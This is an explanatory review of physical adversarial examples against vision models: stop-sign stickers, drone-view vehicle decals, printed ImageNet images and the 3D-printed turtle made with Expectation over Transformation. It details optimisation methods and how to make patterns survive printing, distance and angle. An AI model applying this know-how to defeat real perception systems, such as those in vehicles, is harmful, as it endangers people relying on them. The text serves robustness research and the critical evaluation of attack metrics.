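# What physical adversarial examples need to keep working across distance, angle, weather and cameras

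## What a physical adversarial example has to survive

A physical adversarial example is a real object, print, sticker or garment designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer when a camera or other sensor supplies its input. A well-known case is a set of stickers that makes a road-sign model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An adversarial example is any input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output, and researchers first made them by altering image files. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, pointed out that earlier attacks on neural networks all assumed an attacker who could feed data directly to the model. They tested whether adversarial images would still fool a model after being printed and photographed with a phone, and often they did.

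The digital version is an optimisation problem. Take an image x and a model f that gives it the correct label y. The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation δ, meaning the change to the original image, that makes the model output a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for instance as the largest shift in any one pixel. The constraint is awkward to handle directly, so Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, follow common practice and minimise λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), t) instead. The loss J is small when the model's output is close to t, and the weight λ controls how heavily large perturbations are penalised.

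A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any error. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute the gradient of J, which gives the direction to change each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, and has to search by trial and error or build the pattern on a substitute model, in which case it may not work on the real one. The model may be a classifier, which names what an image shows, or a detector, which also finds each object and draws a box around it. Attacks on detectors usually aim to make the box disappear.

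That objective contains exactly one image. A digital attacker can live with this, because he sets the pixels that the model receives. A physical attacker sets a surface, once, and the world then produces the pixels, different ones in every frame. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the difference into the formula. The model no longer receives x + δ. It receives

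x + R(M(δ), c)

where M is manufacture (printing, painting, sewing), R is the re-sampling of the result by a sensor, and c is the viewing condition, drawn from an open-ended set. The attacker chooses δ and never learns c in advance. (The plus sign simplifies things: a patch, which is a visible, bounded printed pattern placed on or near an object, covers the surface under it.)

### From the file to the model

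An adversarial decal for the flat top of a vehicle might be a square two metres across, stored as a file of 256 by 256 coloured cells. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, optimised decals like this against models that process images from drones. Most of their work is simulation, but they also took measurements from a real printer.

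Printing alters the colours. When a chart of 216 colours was printed and scanned, the median gap between the requested and reproduced colour was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, on which a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the average colour strength fell by 46%. Smoother paper also holds fine detail better. The duller palette did not always make decals less effective. Over three runs each, decals restricted to the measured colours beat decals with a full colour range on three of six segmentation models (models that label every pixel), but lost to them on an open-vocabulary segmenter and two of four detectors. The experimenters tested colour strength and the number of inks as explanations, and the results supported neither.

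The pattern also has to survive changes in lighting and weather. Sunlight, shade and street lamps each change the tint and brightness of the printed colours differently, and glare can wash out part of a glossy surface. Haze lowers the contrast of the whole pattern, while rain and dirt cover parts of it.

Viewing geometry does more lasting damage. An object's width in the image is its real width times the focal length in pixels, divided by the distance. With the simulated camera of Shrestha and colleagues, whose focal length is about 711 pixels, the decal spans roughly 71 pixels from a height of 20 metres, 36 from 40 metres and 24 from 60. At 40 metres, each image pixel averages a block of about seven by seven decal cells. Later processing can't recover finer detail, so only coarse structure can have an effect at that height. An oblique view also compresses the pattern in one direction, to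 half its width at 60 degrees.

The lens and sensor add blur, distortion and noise, and a moving camera smears the pattern. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, note that cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels. This is partly why attackers often penalise rough texture.

The image signal processor, hardware or software that turns raw sensor readings into a finished image, then applies white balance, contrast curves, noise reduction and sharpening. Compression usually follows. Two phones pointed at the same decal can therefore produce different colours and edges.

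Finally, software fits the image to the model's input. A classifier needs the photograph cropped to the object first. Kurakin and colleagues printed QR codes in the corners of each sheet so that a program could straighten and crop the photographs. A detector takes the whole frame, but at a fixed size. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) uses images of 640 by 640 pixels for detectors and 448 by 448 for vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and can answer with box coordinates. A pattern that spans a tenth of the frame is therefore 64 pixels across for the detectors and about 45 for the vision-language models.

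The model runs only after these steps, and it may not be the one the attacker optimised against. Shrestha and colleagues tested the whole chain at small scale by photographing printed decals on die-cast vehicles from proportionally short distances. The attack succeeded in none of the 21 pairs of photographs taken within the simulated range of altitudes. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the simulation.

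### Four constraints

Eykholt and colleagues, who wanted stickers that would work on real road signs, grouped the difficulties under four headings.

Environmental conditions are the broadest challenge for a physical adversarial example. A single perturbation on a sign has to keep working as the distance and angle to a car's camera change continuously, and as light, weather and debris on the sign or lens vary.

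The attacker also can't control the background, which shifts with the position of the camera. Digital attacks usually spread their changes over the entire image, but an attacker targeting a road sign can change only the sign. Eykholt and colleagues confine the perturbation to the sign with a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that blocks changes everywhere else.

The perturbation also has to be strong enough for the camera to register. Many digital perturbations are too faint for people to notice, and a camera may miss them too. The minimum strength depends on the sensor, so physical attackers mostly give up on invisibility and use changes that look innocent, such as graffiti.

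Finally, a physical adversarial example has to survive fabrication error. The perturbation can only use colours that can be printed on paper or vinyl, and the printer will reproduce even those imperfectly. The usual remedy is a non-printability score, which penalises colours that a given printer cannot reproduce. In the version Eykholt and colleagues use, each colour in the pattern adds to the score the product of its distances to all the printable colours, which is zero when it matches any of them. Shrestha and colleagues object that people typically compute this score against a generic list of colours, without measuring the printer they will use.

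The constraints also conflict. An attacker who can't alter the background has fewer pixels to change, and so has reason to change each one more. Strong changes call for saturated colours, which printers reproduce badly and passers-by notice. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) describe a trilemma between effectiveness, stealth and robustness, in which existing attacks usually give up some of one for another.

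### Universal over what?

Researchers call a pattern "universal" in three senses. In each sense, a different letter varies in the expression f(x + R(M(δ), c)).

When c varies, one fixed physical pattern has to work on the same object, against the same model, under many viewing conditions. Persistence is how well the pattern keeps its effect as those conditions change. A persistent pattern needs coarse shapes, printable colours and an effect that doesn't depend on exact alignment. The standard method for making one is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimises a single pattern for its average effect over randomly sampled viewing conditions.

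When x varies, the pattern has to work on scenes, objects or people that the attacker has never photographed. Robustness to distance and blur doesn't help with this. A perturbation made for one stop sign can exploit that sign's red and its lettering, while a patch for any vehicle has to produce the whole effect by itself. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this weakens a patch, using 24 simulated frames. When they fitted a separate patch to each frame, it defeated the segmentation model every time. A single patch shared across 855 training images succeeded in 58% of the frames, and in 42% when it also had to be printable. The drop was larger in the share of the vehicle's pixels erased outside the decal, from 47% for the single-frame patches to 6.5% for the shared patch.

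The comparison has two limits. The experimenters scored each single-frame patch on the frame it was fitted to, so these patches were never a usable attack. The 855 images also differ in altitude and placement, not just in vehicle, so both x and c vary. But overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because a shared patch did little better on its own training images than on new vehicles. This suggests that the gap comes from requiring one patch to work on many images.

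When f varies, the pattern has to work against models that the attacker couldn't inspect. The other two kinds of universality don't ensure this, since a pattern can work in every view of every car and still depend on a quirk of one network. Transfer is also hard to predict. Shrestha and colleagues optimised printable decals with white-box access to a small segmentation model, SegFormer-B0. The decals succeeded 14.7% of the time against that model, 1.7% against the larger SegFormer-B2, and 77.5% against DeepLabv3-R101, which wasn't used in the optimisation. DeepLabv3-R101 seems fragile in general, though, since an unoptimised decal of the same size defeated it 17.3% of the time.

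*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats robustness to physical conditions and transfer between models as separate bottlenecks. It argues that better simulation of optics has largely dealt with the first, leaving transfer as the main obstacle. The distinction is useful, but the claim about robustness seems premature. Supporting it would require tests over a wide range of conditions, but most studies report results at a few sampled distances or viewpoints, according to *AdvScene* (2026).

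### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of test images in which the attack achieves its stated aim. But models also fail on unaltered objects, most often in the distant, oblique or dim views that a physical attack is supposed to withstand. Liang and colleagues ran eleven models on street images taken from a moving vehicle, each showing one person and no patch. The best model located the person in 90.7% of the images and the worst in 27.6%. If every miss counted as a success, the attack success rate against the worst model would be 72.4% without any attack.

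The attack success rate therefore needs a baseline measured without the attack. Eykholt and colleagues count an image only if the model correctly classifies the unaltered sign from the same distance and angle. Shrestha and colleagues apply the same rule to vehicles. If the model detects none of the unaltered vehicles, they report the rate as undefined, because a zero would wrongly suggest that the attack had failed.

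Comparing detection with and without a patch doesn't isolate the effect of the patch's pattern, because the patch also hides whatever is behind it. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019) put a green vase behind a sheet of Plexiglas, stuck two-inch patches on the sheet, locked the camera's exposure, focus and white balance, and ran a detector on 500 frames per condition. With the vase one inch behind the sheet under an LED bulb, the detector found it in none of the frames without a patch and in all 500 with a square of plain white paper on the sheet. With the vase at ten inches under a halogen bulb, the detector found it in all 500 frames without a patch and in none with the white square. Averaged over all conditions, the white paper lowered detection by 24 percentage points, while one of the three optimised patches lowered it by only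 13.5.

This is why careful tests include a dummy. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) compares patches shown on a screen with a black screen and random noise. Shrestha and colleagues subtract the success rate of an unoptimised decal of the same size. Liang and colleagues count only images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey patch.

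The choice changes the number a great deal. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 100 unaltered objects, misses 20 more when a grey square covers part of them, and a further 10 when the square carries the adversarial pattern:

| How the test counts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every miss | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Only objects found when clean | 30 of 70 | 43% |
| The same, minus the grey square's rate | 30 of 70 less 20 of 70 | 14% |
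| Only objects found behind the grey square | 10 of 50 | 20% |

In real tests against four detectors, the decals of Shrestha and colleagues had raw success rates of 2.9% to 6.8%. Putting any object of that size on the vehicle accounted for between about a third and nine tenths of each rate. A drawback of conditioning on a grey patch is that each model ends up with a different set of test images. For the weakest model in the study by Liang and colleagues, only 305 of 999 street images remained. Their patches were also digital overlays, so the results don't include the effects of printing the patches or photographing them.

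Even a well-controlled success rate is an average over the conditions the tester picked. One printable decal by Shrestha and colleagues succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in 12.7% of all simulated views in which the model had found the clean vehicle. From nearly overhead, the rate was 69.1% at 19 to 30 metres and 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. It was zero at more than 60 degrees from the vertical. A tester who kept the drone low could have reported a powerful attack with the same decal. This is the argument for mapping a patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions under which it succeeds.

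## Printed images that fail when the distance changes

Kurakin and colleagues tested their printed images under fairly gentle conditions. They used an office printer to print clean and perturbed copies of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5X phone in normal indoor light. They deliberately didn't fix the exact distance or lighting, but they held the camera roughly square to the page. They then straightened and cropped the pictures and gave them to the classifier, Inception v3, at their original size. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive this process.

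They compared three white-box methods. Each can change any colour value by at most ε on the usual 0–255 scale. The largest ε in the print test was 16, a change that people see as slight noise if they notice it at all.

The fast method takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss J for the correct label y, and moves every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(∇J(f(x), y))

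The basic iterative method changes each pixel value by one level per step, recomputes the gradient after each step and keeps the total change to each pixel within the limit ε. With ε at 16, it takes 20 steps. The least-likely-class method uses the same small steps to push the image towards the label the model considers least probable, so the model might label a dog as an aeroplane instead of another breed of dog.

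To measure the damage done by the camera, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate. Take all the images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed. The destruction rate d is the share of these that the model labels correctly again after some transformation, in this case printing, photographing and cropping:

d = N(clean right, perturbed wrong, photographed perturbed right) / N(clean right, perturbed wrong)

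The survival rate is 1 − d. For randomly chosen images and ε at 16, the results were:

| Method | Model correct on perturbed files | Model correct on photographs of perturbed prints | Model correct on photographs of clean prints | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 59.6% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 27.8% |

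The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack on the digital files but the weakest on the photographs, even though any wrong label counted as survival, not just the target label. Each row comes from a separate random draw of 102 images, so gaps of a few points mean little, but these survival rates differ by much more than that.

### Why the subtler perturbations did worse

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods use subtler perturbations, which the camera is more likely to destroy. The fast method makes one large change based on one rough estimate of which direction raises the loss. An iterative method re-estimates the direction repeatedly and produces a finer pattern that seems to depend on neighbouring pixels having particular values. Printing and photographing the image disturb those values.

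The researchers repeated the test using only images for which the digital attack had already worked, with the model at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. An attacker would naturally choose such images. To the researchers' surprise, survival rose to 94.9% for the fast method but fell to 40.0% for the basic iterative method and 12.5% for the least-likely-class method. The iterative methods had apparently gained their extra confidence from details that were lost when the images were photographed.

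Simulated transformations of 1,000 images gave similar results. Losing fine detail did more harm than a general shift in colour. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the examples made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression were much more harmful, with destruction rates of up to 80–90% for the iterative methods.

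The attack methods rank in the same order when the images are tested on a different model without a camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took images that fooled one copy of Inception v3 and tried them on a second copy, trained from a different random start. The second copy also misclassified 56% of the fast images, 46% of the basic iterative images and 13% of the least-likely-class images. The researchers suggest overfitting to one network's parameters as a possible explanation, but they didn't test it.

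Survival rates can overstate an attack's success, because an image counts as surviving if the model mislabels its photograph for any reason, including poor photo quality. When Kurakin and colleagues set ε to 2 and again picked images that had fooled the model with high confidence in digital form, the model mislabelled 6.9% of the photographs of least-likely-class images. It also mislabelled 7.8% of the photographs of the clean versions, so there is no sign that the attack survived. The evidence of survival is much clearer for the fast method at ε = 16, where the model mislabelled 94.9% of the photographs of adversarial images and 18.2% of those of the clean versions.

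### The same print from three times as far away

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of distance in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of them, and perturbed the crops to defeat YOLO, a popular detector. Because a detector doesn't output a single label for an attacker to change, they pushed its whole output towards zero so that it would detect nothing. They used the fast method, an iterative version of it, and L-BFGS, an older optimisation routine that searches for a small perturbation. To give the attacks a better chance, they allowed much larger changes than Kurakin and colleagues had, including 51 levels for the fast method.

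They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a webcam from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They did the same with 30 signs perturbed against a road-sign classifier, but ran YOLO on those photographs too.

| Pattern made against | Method | Signs detected, 0.5 m | Signs detected, 1.5 m | Destruction rate, 0.5 m | Destruction rate, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | None (clean print) | 65% | 28% | – | – |
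| YOLO | Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| YOLO | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | None (clean print) | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Classifier | Fast | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

The iterative attack on YOLO is the clearest case. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected the perturbed signs 45% as often as the clean ones (29/65). At 1.5 metres, it detected them 96% as often (27/28), so the attack had almost no effect.

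But YOLO detected about the same share of perturbed signs at both distances (29% and 27%). The ratio rose because YOLO detected far fewer of the clean signs. This is another case of the weak-baseline problem, since an attack can have little effect on a detector that already misses 72% of clean signs.

The destruction rate is the better measure here. The published percentages fit a count of only those signs whose clean print YOLO had detected from the same distance. On that count, the attack failed to hide 21 of 65 signs at 0.5 metres and 24 of 28 at 1.5 metres. Even this comparison may overstate the effect of distance, because the 28 signs that YOLO could detect from further away were presumably the easy ones. If all 28 were among the original 65 and included all 21 that the attack had failed to hide up close, the destruction rate for those 28 rose only from 75% to 86%. If they included fewer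 of the 21, the rise was steeper. The published totals are compatible with both cases.

But the fast pattern made against the classifier worked better from further away, with its destruction rate falling from 70% to 22%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its coarser shapes, which a camera can still pick up at 1.5 metres. They conclude that a perturbation works best at a particular distance, which needn't be the nearest. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. YOLO detected only about nine of the 30 clean prints at 1.5 metres, so 22% means two signs out of nine, and the other two patterns made against the classifier did not improve with distance.

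These distances also need scaling up, because an A4 sheet is 21 cm wide and a large American stop sign is 76 cm. If the printed sign filled the width of the page, 0.5 and 1.5 metres correspond to about 1.8 and 5.4 metres from a real sign. A car travelling at 30 mph needs around 15 metres to brake, according to Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. An attack that had faded by 5 metres would therefore not work at the distance where the car has to start braking.

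Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, with a windscreen camera and YOLO processing two frames per second. YOLO rarely misidentified the perturbed signs. It labelled one a sports ball in two frames, which they attribute to low resolution and ordinary detector error. At 25 mph, a car covers 5.6 metres between frames, so a pass at normal speed would yield only a few close views. In a smaller test of angle, with the camera about 20 cm from a poster, YOLO consistently reported the perturbed sign as a toilet from one viewing angle but still recognised the clean sign.

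From this they argue that a car could protect itself by taking a rolling majority vote over recent frames, since most frames would be right. Wang and colleagues later found some support for this when they measured detection rates on printed signs outdoors and fed those rates into a driving simulator with an object tracker. None of the existing attacks they tried made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph until they redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance.

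Their measurements also show how much a weak baseline can inflate an attack's success rate. Against the old YOLO v2 detector, one sticker attack had an average success rate of 71.2% across nine distance bands from 4 to 45 metres. But YOLO v2 never detected the sign beyond 20 metres even without stickers, and averaging its misses on the clean sign in the same way gives 66.4%.

### How distance removes a pattern

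A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, as with the decals seen from a drone. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide spans 150 pixels at 5 metres and 25 pixels at 30 metres. A detail 2 cm wide shrinks from 4 pixels to 0.67.

At that size, each pixel averages the detail with its surroundings. Suppose the perturbation consists of 2 cm stripes, alternately lighter and darker than the sign by 51 levels. At 30 metres, each pixel covers 3 cm. A pixel centred on a light stripe also covers half a centimetre of dark stripe on each side, so it records only a third of the difference, or 17 levels. A pixel centred on the edge between two stripes records no difference. The camera therefore records a faint pattern that repeats every 12 cm instead of every 4 cm, as printed. At the same distance, blocks 10 cm wide would be 3.3 pixels across, so some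 pixels would record the full difference.

Resizing an image in software can remove detail just as distance does. The version of YOLO that Lu and colleagues describe takes images 448 pixels wide. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 pixels to that width removes as much detail as moving the camera 4.3 times as far away, so the 2 cm detail becomes smaller than one pixel before the camera is 5 metres away.

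Averaging doesn't explain every failure, since some patterns also break when the image gets slightly larger. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) showed a picture of a cat that Inception v3 classified as a desktop computer. Enlarging it by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". At Inception v3's usual input width of 299 pixels, that moves the edges of the picture by about 0.3 pixels. This loses hardly any detail, but it makes every pixel a slightly different blend of its neighbours. The prints of Kurakin and colleagues must have gone through larger shifts when the software straightened them, and most of the fast ones still worked, so how finely the attacker has tuned the pattern clearly matters a great deal.

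A sign viewed at an angle appears narrower, in proportion to the cosine of the viewing angle, and on a road this matters mainly at close range. A camera passing 4 metres to the side of a sign views it at about 8 degrees from 30 metres back, which narrows it by 1%, and at 39 degrees from 5 metres back, which narrows it by 22%. A car approaching the sign therefore captures more detail as the pattern becomes more distorted.

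Distance still weakens much newer patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the detector's average precision, which measures how well it finds objects and places boxes around them, recovered from 60% with the camera right next to a printed patch to 85% at 9 metres. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports that patches generally lost their effect between 2 and 9 metres, but with large spikes at some distances, which it attributes to losses in the camera, ambient light and other factors. The number of pixels a pattern covers in the image limits what it can do from far away, but that number alone isn't enough to predict the success rate at each distance.

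### A curiosity, or a problem nobody had solved yet

Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could construct examples that are adversarial under many or most viewing conditions. They thought such a construction would reveal a lot about how deep networks represent patterns. If it proved impossible, they saw "a good prospect that adversarial examples can be reduced to a curiosity".

The title of Lu and colleagues' 2017 paper, "NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles", overstates their evidence. They made every printed pattern with a method that optimises a single digital image and makes no allowance for distance or angle. They also concede that their attack on YOLO targeted outputs unrelated to the stop sign, which may have made it weak. Their experiments show that ordinary digital attacks tend to fail when the camera moves, but they can't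 show that an attack designed for movement would fail too. Kurakin and colleagues had already described their own success rates as a lower bound, which an attacker could beat by modelling the camera.

Within weeks, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) answered this for classifiers by introducing EOT, which optimises one pattern over many views. Whether a printed pattern could fool detectors across distances and angles was still disputed that October. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out that cropping an image tightly to a sign and resizing the crop removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the classifier runs. They were criticising a test of stop-sign stickers, but their point also applies to the straightened and cropped prints of 2016. A detector has to find the sign itself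 and rarely places its box exactly, so a pattern also has to work when it is off-centre in that box. Lu and colleagues saw no evidence that such a pattern existed, but later attacks on detectors provided some.

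## A 3D-printed turtle built to work from every angle

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok used Expectation over Transformation (EOT) to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that Inception v3 would label it a rifle, a target they had picked at random. Inception v3 did so in 82 of 100 photographs.

### Optimising over many views

In EOT, the attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations. Each transformation t turns the surface the attacker controls into an image the classifier might receive. (Earlier, t stood for the target label, which is y* here.) For a flat picture, t might rotate, enlarge and darken it. For a solid object, t renders it from one direction, at one distance and against one background. The attacker changes only the object's texture, meaning the colours on its surface, not its shape.

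EOT then looks for the texture x′ that maximises

E<sub>t∼T</sub> [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

E<sub>t∼T</sub> is the average over transformations drawn from T, and P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives the target label in one view. The logarithm heavily penalizes views in which the attack almost completely fails. A view adds −0.1 to the sum being averaged if the target label gets 90%, but −4.6 if it gets 1%.

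The other term penalises visible change. It compares renderings of the altered texture x′ and the original texture x from the same view, using LAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. It compares rendered views rather than texture files because some parts of a file may cover a large area of the shell while others are out of sight. The weight λ sets how much success the attacker will give up for a less visible change. Athalye and colleagues started with a hard limit on the average perceived difference, but replaced it with this penalty because the penalty is easier to optimise.

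No one can compute the average over all possible views exactly, so the method estimates it from samples:

1. Draw a batch of transformations from T. For solid objects, the batch size was 40.
2. Render the current texture under each transformation.
3. Run the classifier on each rendering, and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every cell of the texture.
4. Average the gradients and move the texture a small step in the direction that raises the objective, keeping every colour value between 0 and 1.
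5. Go back to the first step with a new batch.

In the fourth step, changes that help in many views add up, while those that help in one view and hurt in another mostly cancel out. A pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment is therefore unlikely to develop, because the alignment differs in every rendering.

Computing new poses was slow, so Athalye and colleagues reused up to 80% of the previous batch and included at least eight new poses in each batch.

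### Getting a gradient through the renderer

The third step needs to know how each texture cell affects the classifier's output. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, gives the effect of each image pixel. The remaining link is from texture cells to image pixels, and it turns out to be simple. Once the pose and the other settings are fixed, every pixel in the rendering is a weighted sum of texture cells plus a constant. The whole rendering is

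Mx + b

where x is the texture written as a long list of numbers, M holds the weights and b holds the background. A pixel that falls 70% on one cell and 30% on its neighbour has the value 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂. If brightening that pixel raises the objective at a rate of 10, then the first cell receives a gradient of 7 from it and the second receives 3. For the whole image, with g as the list of pixel gradients, the texture's gradient is Mᵀg.

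Ordinary renderers already work out which part of the texture each pixel shows. Athalye and colleagues modified one to output this information, used it to build M and b, and differentiated Mx + b instead of the renderer. They had to recompute M and b for every new pose.

Cells on the far side of the turtle have zero weight in M, so they get a gradient only from poses that show them, which is another reason to sample many poses. The trick also requires keeping the shape fixed, because changing the shape changes M.

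### What went into T

For the printed objects, T also had to cover the camera, the light in the room and the printer's mistakes. These are the ranges that Athalye and colleagues sampled from:

| What varied | Flat images | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 22.5° either way | Any |
| Size or distance | Scale 0.9 to 1.4 | Camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Position | Anywhere in the frame | Shifts of up to 0.05 |
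| Background | – | Solid colours |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Sensor noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

Brightness changes fit the same scheme, because multiplying the image by a and adding k gives a(Mx + b) + k, which is still linear in the texture x. Adjusting red, green and blue separately imitates both tinted light and inaccurate printed colors.

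The non-printability score relies on a fixed list of printable colours, which would have been of limited use here because the colour error varied from one print to the next. Athalye and colleagues instead looked for a texture that would still work when the colours came out wrong. They allowed for errors large enough to move a channel value of 0.5 to anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, if the multiplication comes first. They expected that a more accurate printer, or a more detailed model of its colour range, would have let them use a smaller perturbation.

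### Results in simulation and in print

The measure of success is adversariality, the probability that the classifier gives the target label under a transformation drawn at random from T:

E<sub>t∼T</sub> [C(t(x′), y*)]

C is 1 if the classifier outputs y* and 0 otherwise. The average of C over many views of one object is its targeted attack success rate. Athalye and colleagues estimated this rate by sampling new transformations in simulation and by photographing the printed objects.

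For the flat test, the researchers took the first 1,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, gave each a random target label, and checked each resulting image under 1,000 transformations. For the simulated objects, they paired each of ten 3D models, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 random target labels. They then printed a turtle and a baseball.

| Test | Views of each | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label | Correct label without the attack |
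|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 1,000 | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 70.0% |
| 200 simulated objects | 100 | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 68.8% |
| Printed turtle (target: rifle) | 100 | 82% | 16% | 2% | 100% |
| Printed baseball (target: espresso) | 100 | 59% | 31% | 10% | 100% |

Mistakes that a classifier makes even without an attack inflate many attack success rates, but they matter much less here. Without an attack, the classifier misread about 30% of the simulated views but gave the target label in only 0.01% of all views. It also recognised the unaltered prints every time.

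Many of the wrong labels were related to the target. When the classifier did not label the turtle a rifle, its most common answers were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", in that order. It often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". If any incorrect label counts as a success, as in an untargeted attack, the turtle succeeded in 98% of the photographs and the baseball in 90%.

labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) claims that its objects reliably fool networks "no matter how the objects are looked at". That is fair for the turtle if any wrong label counts, but too strong for the baseball. The network failed to give the baseball the intended wrong label in 41 of 100 photographs, including ten in which it labeled the baseball correctly.

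Two printed objects are also too few to show how much printing weakens the attack. The turtle's 82% is close to the simulated average of 83.4%, but the simulated objects varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points and a long tail of poor results, and the printed textures had to work across a wider distribution of transformations, T. The gap between the turtle and the baseball could come from the shape, the target label or the print, and one of each object isn't enough to tell which.

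### Any angle, but nearly one distance

The table of ranges allows any rotation, so the optimisation covered views of the turtle from above, below and behind. To test this, Athalye and colleagues photographed the objects while walking around them and moving them up and down. They concede that viewpoints gathered this way are not a random sample.

The range of distances is very narrow by comparison. The camera was between 2.5 and 3.0 units away (simulation units, which don't convert to metres), so the turtle appeared at most 20% larger in one view than in another. The flat images varied somewhat more in size, by a factor of 1.56. By contrast, Lu and colleagues had tripled their camera's distance, and a stop sign grows sixfold in the image as a car approaches from 30 metres to 5. The turtle is strong evidence that one texture can work from almost any direction, but it gives very little evidence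 that a texture can work across a wide range of distances.

It also fits one object and one network. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that perturbations made to work on many images were no more robust to transformations than ordinary ones, so persistence and universality over images have to be built in separately. The same kind of objective can do both. As *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) sets out, a patch p can be optimised by averaging over scenes x as well as transformations:

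maximise E<sub>x∼X, t∼T</sub> [P(y* | A(t(p), x))]

Here X is a collection of scenes, and A pastes the transformed patch into one of them.

### Limits on what T can contain

EOT gives no guarantee for views outside T, and the ranges used for the printed objects leave out glare, cast shadows, rain and motion blur. The turtle may still work in some of these conditions, and Athalye and colleagues show it labelled a rifle in three very different kinds of light. They describe their model of the camera and renderer as crude, and suggest modelling the expected views more precisely when a stronger guarantee matters.

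Widening T, the distribution of transformations an example must survive, usually requires a larger perturbation. A picture that only has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees needs less change than one that also has to survive shifting and resizing. The simulated objects, which had to work in any pose, had an average perceived difference per pixel about 100 times that of the flat images. The two experiments differ in more than pose, so the factor of 100 only roughly indicates how much larger the perturbation must be to work in any pose.

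As late as 2020, *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* described the trade-off between attack success and the range of transformations covered as uninvestigated. In the tests of *AdvScene*, widening that range eventually brought diminishing returns.

For some distributions of transformations, no adversarial pattern works. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which leaves no trace of the pattern. A more ordinary case is a camera so far away that the whole object covers only a handful of pixels. The attack can also fail when the limit on visible change is too tight, even if the distribution T is reasonable.

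### When a good average hides a bad view

An adversariality of 82% doesn't show where the other 18% of views are. They could be scattered around the turtle or all lie in one direction, from which the attack would fail every time.

EOT's objective can favour a texture that fails in a few views over one that works in all of them. Suppose the classifier gives the target label a probability of 99% in 95 out of 100 views of texture A, and 1% in the other five. For texture B, it gives the target label 78% in all 100 views. B never fails, because no other label can exceed 22%. But the average log-probability is −0.240 for A and −0.248 for B, so A scores higher under EOT's objective.

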